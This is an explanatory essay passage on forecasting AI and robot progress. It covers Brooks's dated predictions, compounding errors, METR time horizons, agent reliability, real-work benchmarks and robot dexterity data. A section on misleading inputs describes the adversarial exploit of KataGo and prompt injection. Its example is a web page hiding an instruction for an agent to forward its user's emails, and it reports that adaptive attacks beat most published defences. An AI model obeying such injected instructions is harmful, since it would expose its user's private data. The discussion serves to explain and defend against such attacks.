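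Brooks reports that in mid-2026 Waymo had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny share of the cars there. It served five major US cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, but in May it stopped driving on freeways after several safety incidents. The service also depends on people whom passengers rarely see. Remote staff can tell a car to ignore a traffic light that has lost power, and gig workers shut doors that passengers leave open.

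Cotra, however, thinks that self-driving cars were slow to arrive mainly because their software wasn't clever enough, and that humanoid robots have the same problem. If she is right, rapid progress in AI could make the next machines arrive much faster than Waymo's did. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that automating a chip factory would also be far more profitable than delivering lunch. These are good reasons not to treat 39 years as a normal delay, but they answer Lee's points about repairs and factories less well, because better software would reduce those problems without removing them.

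Physical technology can also spread faster than informed people expect. Brooks admits SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket surprised him. It had flown 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026, which he calculates as growth of 38% a year. One of his own companies has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. Lee's two histories are informative, but he picked them knowing how they had turned out.

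### Brooks's dated predictions

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and space travel, and he has scored them every year since. In most of them he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year. In mid-2026 he settled seven more early, reasoning that the remaining months couldn't change the result. The table gives some of those about robots and cars.

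| Milestone | Brooks's date in 2018 | His view in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Correct |
| Robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks | No earlier than 2028 | Correct, and still much further away |
| Robot that carries a parcel from a van into a house | No earlier than 2028 | Correct, and will take a lot longer |
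| Expensive robot that can get around almost any US home | No earlier than 2030 | Date looks too early, since no lab has shown it |
| Dexterous robot hands in general use | No earlier than 2030, by 2040 | Open |
| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere in an area | No earlier than 2032 | Open |

Many readers had thought him very pessimistic in 2018, but in January 2026 he concluded that the predictions had held up well, "though overall I was a little too optimistic". For example, he had expected governments to pay for research on care robots as populations aged, and they didn't. He has since added a forecast that the hands of humanoid robots will remain far worse than human ones beyond 2036.

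Brooks's correct predictions are weak evidence that he can tell when these machines will arrive, because most of his predictions give only an earliest date. A prediction of "no earlier than 2028" can fail only if the event happens sooner, and someone who wrote "no earlier than 2100" beside every item would also have a perfect score so far. His record does show that he was right to doubt the schedules of 2018. His few predictions with a latest date are easier to get wrong, and one of them, regular tourist flights to the edge of space by 2026, has failed.

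Brooks also grades his own predictions. Many people would say that Waymo already picks up and drops off passengers wherever they like within its service area, six years before his earliest date for this. He leaves that prediction open, arguing that a car with remote helpers isn't truly driverless. Yet he agreed to count such cars for his 50-city prediction, where this didn't change the result. By a looser standard, he has been too pessimistic about at least one physical milestone.

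### Does the asymmetry hold?

Past forecasts give little support for a general rule that experts expect mental milestones too late and physical ones too early. The pattern does hold for mathematics, where experts were wrong by decades, and for machines that must work every day among the public. But the surveys contain only four physical milestones with forecast dates near enough to check. One forecast was too early, two were probably too early, and one was too late. Among the mental milestones, forecasts about writing and code were at most a few years too late, and forecasts about games were often too early.

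The pattern looks stronger in conversation than in the surveys, probably because people remember the cases that fit it. They remember broken promises about driverless cars and a famous theorem, but rarely mention Angry Birds or the growth in rocket launches.

Dividing the milestones into single feats and dependable services fits the cases better. An AI has to solve a Millennium Prize problem only once, and a robot has to win only one race. Both happened sooner than experts expected. A taxi service has to succeed on millions of trips, at a price passengers will pay, with few enough breakdowns that repair costs don't use up its income. The division isn't perfect, since folding laundry at a shop employee's speed could also be a single feat. But it explains how a robot could win a race sooner than people expected while Waymo spread more slowly than they expected.

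Several of the Metaculus robot forecasts require only one success or a product on sale, so they don't predict when robots will be dependable. Keeping a power grid or a chip factory running requires very dependable service, so robots will probably manage it well after the first robot can do each of the tasks involved. We can't tell from past cases how long after. Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years from prototype to mass use is plausible for something like a car, but he bases it on few cases, and AI didn't do much of the engineering in any of them.

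## Why does a high test score not guarantee dependable work?

A test score usually counts how many separate problems an AI system solves, and a mistake on one problem doesn't affect the next. Most jobs are chains of steps, in which a mistake carries over. A model that answers 99 out of 100 questions correctly has an excellent score, but if it has the same error rate on each step of a 100-step job, and a single uncorrected mistake ruins the job, it will succeed only about 37% of the time.

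### How small errors compound

If each step succeeds with probability p and failures are independent, the chance of completing n steps without a failure is pⁿ. For a job of 100 steps, this is about 37% when p = 99% and about 90% when p = 99.9%. An improvement of less than one percentage point on a test of single steps therefore turns a job that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. Longer jobs need even lower error rates, since at 99.9% per step the chance of completing 1,000 steps is again only about 37%.

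These figures assume that nobody notices a mistake in time. Better checking can make up for a fairly high error rate. If a system makes an error in a fraction e of its steps and corrects a fraction c of those errors, its chance of success over n steps is [1 − e(1 − c)]ⁿ. A system that errs in 1% of steps but corrects 90% of its errors has a 90% chance of success over 100 steps, the same as a system that errs in 0.1% of steps and corrects none. If the first system corrects 99% of its errors, its chance rises to 99%.

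Checking works only if the error leaves some trace, the system can still undo it, and the checker doesn't share the misunderstanding that caused it. Software often meets the first two conditions, because a programmer can run tests and restore an earlier version, but an error etched into a silicon wafer can't be undone. A model that has misread its instructions may approve its own faulty work because it checks the work against the same misreading.

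Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes trials in early 2026 on two software projects that might have taken people 3 to 30 years of work each. After a person spent an hour or two writing guidance, AI agents wrote tests, ran them and repaired whatever failed. They completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work. The agents often chose poor priorities or stopped too soon, and their programs had bugs. But few of the mistakes were fatal, because the agents could keep revising. In principle, a system that always notices and repairs its errors could complete a task of any length.

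### Why the 80% time horizon is shorter than the 50% one

METR measures how AI agents' success changes with the length of a task. To set each task's length, it pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, usually six times each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which a fitted curve gives it a 50% chance of success. Because task length is measured in human time, an agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

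Agents fail more often on longer tasks, so a higher success rate requires shorter ones. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, according to METR results quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple explanation. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing during every minute that a human would need for the task. Its success rate then falls with task length just as a radioactive substance decays, and its 50% horizon is its half-life. If h is the 50% horizon and t is the length of a task, the success rate is

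S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

and the longest task the agent can do with success rate S is

t = h × log₂(1/S).

For h = 16 hours and S = 80%, log₂(1.25) is about 0.32, so the 80% horizon is about 5 hours. The same formula gives 14 minutes at 99% and 83 seconds at 99.9%.

METR fits a different curve, in which success depends on the logarithm of task length: S(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)ᵏ]. The number k sets how steeply success falls, and GPT-5's two horizons imply that k is about 0.81. The table applies both formulas to an imaginary agent with a 16-hour horizon at 50%.

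| Success rate required | Constant failure rate | METR's type of curve, with GPT-5's slope |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours 9 minutes | 2 hours 55 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 12 seconds |

The constant-rate model overestimated GPT-5's 80% horizon. From the 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, it predicted 44 minutes, nearly twice the measured 25.

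It also gets the pattern of failures wrong. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If failures were random, an agent with GPT-5's half-life would succeed six times in a row on only about one in 15 90-minute tasks, and on even fewer longer ones. Something besides a task's length must therefore affect success, such as whether the task needs a technique the model hasn't learned.

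Retrying doesn't help with a task that the agent always fails. But an employer who knew which tasks were in the successful third could rely on the agent for those, even though it averaged about 50% overall.

Task length is also a poor guide to difficulty for short tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that 2-minute tasks were almost as hard for AI as 30-minute ones. Moving from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. For the same reason, splitting half-hour tasks into short pieces may not make an agent much more dependable.

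The bottom two rows of the table are therefore rough extrapolations under either formula. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and because a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### The latest horizons and the forecasts for them

In May 2026, METR reported an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. On the same day, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. METR (2026) explains in the notes published with those tasks that it had measured human times for only five of the 31 longest and had estimated the others.

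*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder set of tasks that METR released on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. If the models succeed at 40-hour tasks half the time, the task length at which they succeed 80% of the time would be about 7 hours on METR's type of curve, or 13 hours with a constant failure rate.

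Most of the human times in the new set are estimates too, but this affects the horizons more than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) treated the human times in METR's data in different ways and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals.

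Forecasters expected slower progress. In the spring 2026 wave of the LEAP survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would complete software tasks of eight hours or more with 80% success. The median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037. The survey also asked for the longest tasks a model would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Eighteen days later, Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours, with more than seven months of the year left.

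Getting from there to eight hours takes about 1.4 doublings. At the doubling time of 131 days that METR estimated in January, AI would reach an eight-hour horizon in early November 2026. The estimate of 7 to 13 hours for the newest models suggests about the same date. AI has therefore probably reached the milestone already or is very close to it, at least a year before the superforecasters' median forecast and more than three years before the experts'.

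### Different runs, different wording

An agent that can do a task may still fail the next time. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 attempted 19 METR tasks that would take people more than eight hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that the model solved 14 of them (74%) at least once, but only four (21%) reliably.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of inconsistency in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each agent did 165 research and file-handling tasks from the GAIA test and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, and repeated every task five times. The researchers also reworded each instruction five ways, changed the names and formats in the software the agent used, and made some of its tools fail with a probability of 20%.

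The agents coped well with broken tools and changed formats, and most models scored near the top of the scale. Oddly, they had more trouble when an instruction was reworded without changing its meaning, such as "cancel my subscription" becoming "end my plan", though the newest models were modestly better at this. The researchers warn that they tested only a small range of unfamiliar conditions, so the good scores on changed formats don't show that agents can handle whatever comes up in a real workplace.

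Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress brought only small improvements in overall reliability, with moderate gains on the customer-service tasks and almost none on GAIA. Part of the reason is how they score consistency. If an agent succeeds in a fraction p of its runs on a task, its outcome consistency is (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails, while an agent that succeeds in three runs out of five scores 0.04. A model that goes from never solving a task to usually solving it therefore becomes less consistent by this measure, even though it has become more useful.

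The overall score also falls when an agent takes different routes to the same correct answer or uses varying amounts of computation. Such variation matters to an auditor, but less to someone who only needs the answer. The score captures something that accuracy misses, but it doesn't measure how often the agents fail.

The agents' ratings of their own confidence, given after each task, are more worrying for unattended work. Recent models' ratings matched their average success rates more closely than older models' ratings did. But on GAIA, they were no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A manager can plan around an agent that fails one time in ten if it flags the doubtful cases. Otherwise, someone has to check every result or accept that one in ten is wrong.

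### Inputs designed to mislead

Rabanser and colleagues left out deliberate attacks, for which average success rates are a poor guide. An ordinary user meets a rare weakness by accident, perhaps once in 10,000 tries, but an attacker looks for it and then uses it every time. Every copy of a model has the same weakness, so an attack that works on one copy works on all of them.

An AI system can be superhuman on average and still lose to a method that wouldn't work on a beginner. The best-known demonstration comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit KataGo, which plays far better than any human. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though amateurs could easily beat it. It won by getting KataGo to misjudge large ring-shaped groups of stones,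 and a strong amateur learned to do the same without a computer's help. KataGo's developers trained it against this attack, but researchers later found new ones that worked. These results are now mainly of historical interest, since Go programs are narrow systems that can't read or reason about a warning.

For language models, the corresponding problem is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent will read. A page about hotel prices might contain text telling the agent to forward its user's emails. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against this and similar attacks. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates close to zero. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search and human testers, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against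 most of the defences.

The 90% figure is for determined attackers who could try many wordings, so it doesn't mean that 90% of malicious web pages would work. The models tested are also more than a year old. But the difference between near zero and 90% came from how hard the testers tried, which is a good reason to distrust any low figure from a fixed list of attacks.

People fall for tricks too, but a swindler has to persuade each victim separately, and victims warn each other. AI systems that ran power stations without human supervision would need similar protection, such as using several models with different weaknesses.

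### Success on real jobs

METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, but paid work often lacks both. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, uses projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. Its score is the share of projects on which people judge the AI's result to be at least as good as the professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

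This is very fast progress on work that nobody simplified for machines, and it is strong evidence against the idea that AI improves only on artificial tests. In most cases, the freelancer would still have served the client better. But the 41.3% success rate may understate how useful the AI's work is, because a result slightly worse than the professional's counts as a failure, and even a second freelancer wouldn't match the first every time.

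OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how well coding agents perform on work for the company's researchers. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex programming tasks involving the software that runs OpenAI's models.

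*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such data with METR's. Faisal estimates the 80% horizon on real work at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart for models of the same general ability are 41 times longer than Google's figure and 33 times longer than OpenAI's. Naam argues that the gap is growing. Early in the year, Redwood Research had put it at only a factor of two or three, though for 50% success rather than 80%.

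Naam's ratios may be too high, because he inferred METR horizons from the models' scores on other tests. Some tasks that employees give an agent may also be impossible for anyone, which would lower the agent's success rate however capable it is. If more than a fifth of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon. But these objections would have to explain a very large difference, and other evidence also suggests that test scores overstate how dependably models work. Epoch AI gave six leading models tasks from its own work, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

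METR's November update also included tasks that require judgment. Models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to use, but the staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, an improvement on a year earlier, when every model was clearly below it.

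### Does reliability lag, or is the standard just higher?

On METR's tasks, most of the apparent lag in reliability comes from measuring the same progress against a stricter standard. METR finds very similar trends in the length of tasks that models complete with 50% and 80% success (their 50% and 80% horizons). GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 5.5 times as long as its 80% horizon, a gap of roughly two and a half doublings. If both horizons double every 131 days, the 80% horizon reaches any given length about 11 months after the 50% horizon.

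METR hasn't measured horizons at higher success rates, but it expects them to follow a similar trend. If they do, the 99% horizon would trail the 50% horizon by about two years assuming a constant failure rate, or about three years using METR's type of curve. The 99.9% horizon would trail it by about three and a half years or four and a half years, respectively. These delays would matter for any forecast of AI that runs essential services, but they are much shorter than the decades some forecasters expect.

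The figures from OpenAI roughly fit this account. If agents complete 46% of tasks of around three hours, their 50% horizon on real work is about two and a half hours, and METR's type of curve would put their 80% horizon at 27 minutes. Naam's 16 minutes is not much shorter. The 50% horizon on OpenAI's real work is already far below the working week that METR reports, so most of the shortfall comes from the tasks being harder and vaguer, not from the agents being unusually inconsistent.

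Large projects that are easy to check are an exception, because reliability does lag on them. Redwood Research expected that by the end of 2026 AI would have a 50% horizon of years to decades on such projects, but a 90% horizon of hours or days. With a constant failure rate, the 90% horizon would be about a seventh of the 50% one, so a 50% horizon of one year would imply a 90% horizon of nearly eight weeks. Correcting errors seems to let agents finish some enormous projects, but not to prevent occasional failures on small ones.

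People are not perfectly reliable either. METR's horizons use only the times of humans who succeeded, and ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts would raise the AI horizons by 28–47%. Swain and Guttmann's 1983 handbook on human error, written for the US nuclear regulator, estimates that an operator following a long written procedure skips about one step in 100. At that rate, the operator has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error, the same as an AI system that is 99% reliable at each step. If the operator has to tick off each step, the estimate falls to three skipped steps in 1,000, and the chance rises to 74%.

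Organisations fail much less often than their members do. US aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, as Rabanser and colleagues note, and it doesn't expect any pilot or mechanic to meet that standard alone. It relies on checklists, second opinions, spare systems and accident investigations. AI systems could use the same methods, and software makes some of them easier to apply, since a company can run ten checkers as readily as one.

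Ten copies of one model are much less useful than ten independent colleagues because the copies can miss the same errors. If a system makes an error in 1% of steps and two independent checkers each catch 90% of the errors, a 100-step job succeeds about 99% of the time. If the second checker misses exactly the errors the first one missed, the success rate is about 90%, the same as with one checker. GPT-5 failed every attempt at a third of its two-hour tasks, so more copies of it would not have helped with those.

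## Why do robots trail AI's mental skills?

Robots still fail at short, clear jobs, while language models doing office work now struggle mainly with long jobs and vague instructions. A model that can write a proof can also recognise a dirty plate, find the dishwasher and explain how to load it, but even with a robot body it will usually fail to get the plate into the rack.

### What robots could do in early 2026

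*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, grades how ready robots were for 14 tasks. The grades are based on reliability, speed compared with a person, cost, and transfer, which is a robot's ability to use a learned skill on new objects, in new places or for new tasks without much retraining. Rivière and Denain graded the best robot for each task, whatever its shape, but counted only machines that sense, decide and act without human control. This excludes most factory robots, which repeat scripted movements.

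| Grade | What it means | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown some of the skills, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting keys and other small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Validated in lab | Robots do most of the task fairly reliably in controlled settings | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
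| Pilot deployment | Robots do real work in a limited area or role | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
| Production deployment | Robots do the work commercially and it pays | Picking warehouse items; underwater inspection |

All three navigation tasks reached the top two grades, but only one of the other eleven did. Rivière and Denain explain that navigation allows larger errors than handling objects. A robot can be 10 cm off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass.

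Warehouse picking is the exception. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, handles books, bottles and bags of sweets at close to human speed. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such systems succeed more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%. For furniture assembly, the closest demonstration was a robot in Berkeley that held planks in place while a person did all the screwing. Amazon can arrange the warehouse around its arm, keep people out of the area and send someone when the arm gets stuck, but these measures don't help a robot assemble an unfamiliar dressing table.

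Household tasks fall between these extremes. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 challenges for robots, from opening a door with a round knob to unlocking one with a key. He expected the hardest to take a year or more. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the company Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within about three months, and Holson cut his estimate of the wait for useful home robots from at least 15 years to at least six. But the company's average success rate on these tasks was about 52%, and its robot took about five times as long as a person to use the key.

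### What changed by December

In April 2026, robots still failed at about 88% of household tasks, according to a Stanford AI Index figure reported in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026). Tests since then have used different tasks, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but progress has clearly been fast.

In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's most capable vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. According to the Chinese news report *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (智东西, 2026), the model closed a toolbox lid in 93% of attempts (up from 0% for its predecessor), took down a hanging cup and set it on a table in 75% (up from 29%), and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52% (up from 0%).

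Google also tried the model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid took metal brackets from bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed, with 96% success. Google didn't disclose the number of attempts, the length of the trial or the speed of the line, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). If the 96% applies to each bracket, the robot would fill a 20-bracket container without a mistake only 44% of the time. That is good for a proof of concept but well below the standard for warehouse picking.

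General language models have produced more surprising results. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model practiced each task five times, could keep only the notes and code it wrote, and then tried the task in ten new rooms. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes across ten tasks, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43.

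The 61% average covers results that varied widely by task. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a tune on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. But the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

Tests on real robots show the same rapid improvement from a low base. The robotics company XDOF gives models control of two-armed robots for 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts in September, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2%, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The newer model also tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no AI had done before in this test.

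Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many such tests into one index, which measures the odds that the best model outscores π0, the leading robot model of October 2024. Those odds doubled about every five months for two years, and have doubled about every five weeks since September. They are now roughly 100 to 1. But in one real-robot test, the best language model still finishes only one in ten of the hardest tasks, and each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115.

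Playground calculates that if the recent pace lasts another year, the best model will finish nine in ten of those tasks, for about $12 each. The cost per finished task would fall because fewer attempts would fail. An attempt already costs around $12, but nine in ten now fail. The projected success rate is doubtful because roughly three-quarters of the gain since September came from two models released eight days apart, which is too little evidence to establish a five-week doubling time. At the slower two-year pace, the model would finish about a quarter of the tasks.

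### Moravec's paradox

The best-known explanation for the lag comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but could hardly match a one-year-old at perception and movement. This contrast became known as Moravec's paradox.

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have had to see, balance and grasp for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is very recent, so evolution has had far longer to refine the brain's machinery for movement. That machinery works so well that people don't notice it. Picking up a cup feels easier than algebra because human brains are better suited to it, not because it takes less computation. A computer doesn't inherit this machinery, so algebra may be easier for it.

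This evolutionary account helps explain why people misjudge which tasks will be hard for robots, but it is a poor guide to when robots will master them. We can't infer how long engineers will need from how long evolution spent on a skill, since engineers can copy working examples and train machines on recorded data. Vision and running are both ancient, yet computers now recognise images well and a robot has beaten the human half-marathon record. The paradox is also partly a selection effect, because people remember the tasks that are easy for us and hard for machines, or the reverse, and have no reason to remark on the many that are easy or hard for both.

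Today's robots also struggle more with handling objects than with moving around, so "perception and movement" is too broad a description of where they fail. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, a September 2026 study from the robot company Galbot, reports 92% success at following route instructions, but only 38.7% on tasks that combined moving around with handling objects, even with help from a trained robot model. Any explanation of the lag has to account for this difference.

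### The shortage of robot data

Language models learn from the large written record of what people think, but people have written down almost nothing about how they move their fingers. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* compares the roughly 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, used to train Meta's Llama model with the largest robot datasets, which hold at most about a million episodes. Each episode records one attempt at a task, including what the robot saw and did.

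Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, called this a 100,000-year data gap in a 2025 article in Science Robotics. His figure is the time a person would need to read a large language model's training text. Stanford's numbers give a similar result. Reading 15 trillion tokens without a break would take about 89,000 years, at three-quarters of a word per token and 240 words a minute. A million robot episodes would last just under one year if each took 30 seconds.

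Reading time is an odd unit for comparing robot data with text. A second of video with joint positions contains far more information, much of it repetitive, than a person reads in a second. Children also learn to handle objects in a few years rather than 100,000, although Moravec argues that they inherit a large head start.

Robots can have a head start as well, because developers no longer train them from scratch. Holson points out that a model trained on text and images has the concept of a teapot, and of filling one with water, before anyone shows it a robot. Google built one of the first VLAs in 2023 by training an existing language model on just 130,000 robot demonstrations (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). Playground finds that language models with higher coding scores usually control robots better. The newest leading models do even better than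 their coding scores predict, and Playground suspects that their developers have begun training them specifically for robots.

Robots could also close the gap by collecting data while they work. If 100,000 robots each worked 20 hours a day, they would record 89,000 years of activity in about 13 months. Goldberg proposes a similar approach, using conventional engineering to make robots good enough to sell and then collecting data from them on the job. But robots have to be useful before anyone will buy 100,000 of them, and a robot that spends a year sorting the same brackets learns little about handling laundry. Simulation is cheaper, but Stanford University warns that simulations often miss the complexity of the real world and need a lot of real data for calibration.

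Variety therefore matters more than total hours. Rivière and Denain consider poor transfer the main obstacle to using robots more widely, and they illustrate it with laundry. One company's robots folded more than 200,000 towels for commercial customers, who accepted 99% of them. Physical Intelligence's robot, which folded a wider range of clothes, succeeded with 95% of T-shirts and shorts but only 75% of harder items such as jeans. Holson says that even an impressive robot may fail if someone changes the table, the lighting or the sock, and that each step towards generality seems to take ten times more data.

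Physical Intelligence used less than nine hours of special training data for most of Holson's challenges. Three tenfold increases would turn nine hours into 9,000, which is more than a year of continuous recording for one robot but less than a week for 100 robots if each has an operator. More varied data seems to help. One of the company's models, trained in about 104 homes, performed almost as well in unfamiliar homes as a model trained in those homes. Poor transfer therefore looks more like the main symptom of too little varied data than a separate cause of the lag.

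### Does dexterity need touch?

More recordings won't help if they leave out the information robots need. In Cotra and Lee's debate, the moderator Clara Collier summarised Brooks's argument that human touch is too rich for today's sensors to capture, so engineers can't record the signals a robot would need to learn from. Lee makes a related point that the human hand combines a great many touch sensors with precise movement in many directions.

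Physical Intelligence's results are a strong reply. Holson chose tasks such as turning a key and spreading peanut butter partly because he thought they required a sense of force. The company's robot has no force sensors, but its wrist cameras let it judge how hard it is pressing from how far the knife bends or the bread sinks. Collier made a similar point in the debate, saying that self-driving cars make up for weaker vision with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

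Some recent failures still fit Brooks's argument. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that a five-fingered hand could unscrew a light bulb 92% of the time but install one only 36% of the time. In a trial described in 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra put a block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only two. Screwing in a bulb and fitting a puzzle piece both require lining up surfaces that the hand or the object hides from view, which people do mostly by feel.

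But these results can't show whether the robot needed better sensors or better control. Playground found no measurable progress on precision tasks in the year to August 2026, but the leader's odds then improved 21-fold within three months. As far as the index shows, the robots gained no new sense of touch in that time, so much of the earlier difficulty was probably in the software. Touch probably matters most where cameras can't see. People find keys in a pocket by feel, for example, and Holson says roboticists don't yet know how robots could do this without touch. Replacing a part behind a server or inside a pump poses the same problem.

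### Slow trials, short batteries and wear

A software company can run thousands of tests at once and delete the failures, but a robot has to make each attempt in real time, and then someone has to put the objects back. itcanthink's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* gives this resetting and the price of hardware as reasons why testing robots costs so much more than testing language models.

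XDOF can run 480 trials a day on six workstations, which is enough to compare two models that succeed 20% and 41% of the time. Showing that a robot is dependable takes far more trials. To be 95% confident that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure, which would take all six workstations just over six days for a single task. For one failure in 100,000, testing would take about 20 months. More workstations would shorten this but cost more. Slow trials therefore delay the last improvements in reliability much more than the early ones, and they can't explain why some robots still fail half the time.

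Energy and durability affect current scores even less, because many tests last a few minutes and use arms fixed to a table, which can draw power from the wall. Both become serious limits when a robot has to move around all day. Rivière and Denain report that the best four-legged robots run for about two hours on a battery, while wheeled robots last 10 to 20 hours but struggle on slopes and rough ground. A slow robot can make up for its low speed by working 20 hours a day, but not if it spends most of that time charging or waiting for repairs.

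High prices make the wear harder to tolerate. Stanford University puts average selling prices for humanoids as high as $200,000 in 2024, though the Unitree G1, the model in Artificial Analysis' simulation, costs about $13,500. An owner could replace a G1 fairly often if it did enough work between failures, but a $200,000 robot would have to last longer.

### Bodies or brains?

Cotra and Lee agree that factories already make thousands of humanoid robots, but that these robots aren't yet very useful. Cotra suspects the problem is their software rather than their hardware, as she does with self-driving cars. Lee accepts that the software might be ready within ten years, but he thinks hands, balance, batteries, durability and repair costs would still limit the robots.

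The best evidence for Cotra's view comes from cases where only the software changed. Before November, models had failed all 143 attempts to spread out a T-shirt in XDOF's test. GPT-6.2 Astra then did it with the same kind of robot arms, so the arms must already have been capable of it. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a simulated test in which a language model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it too awkwardly to lift it properly. When the testers added an instruction to hold the handles, the robot lifted the pot with both hands.

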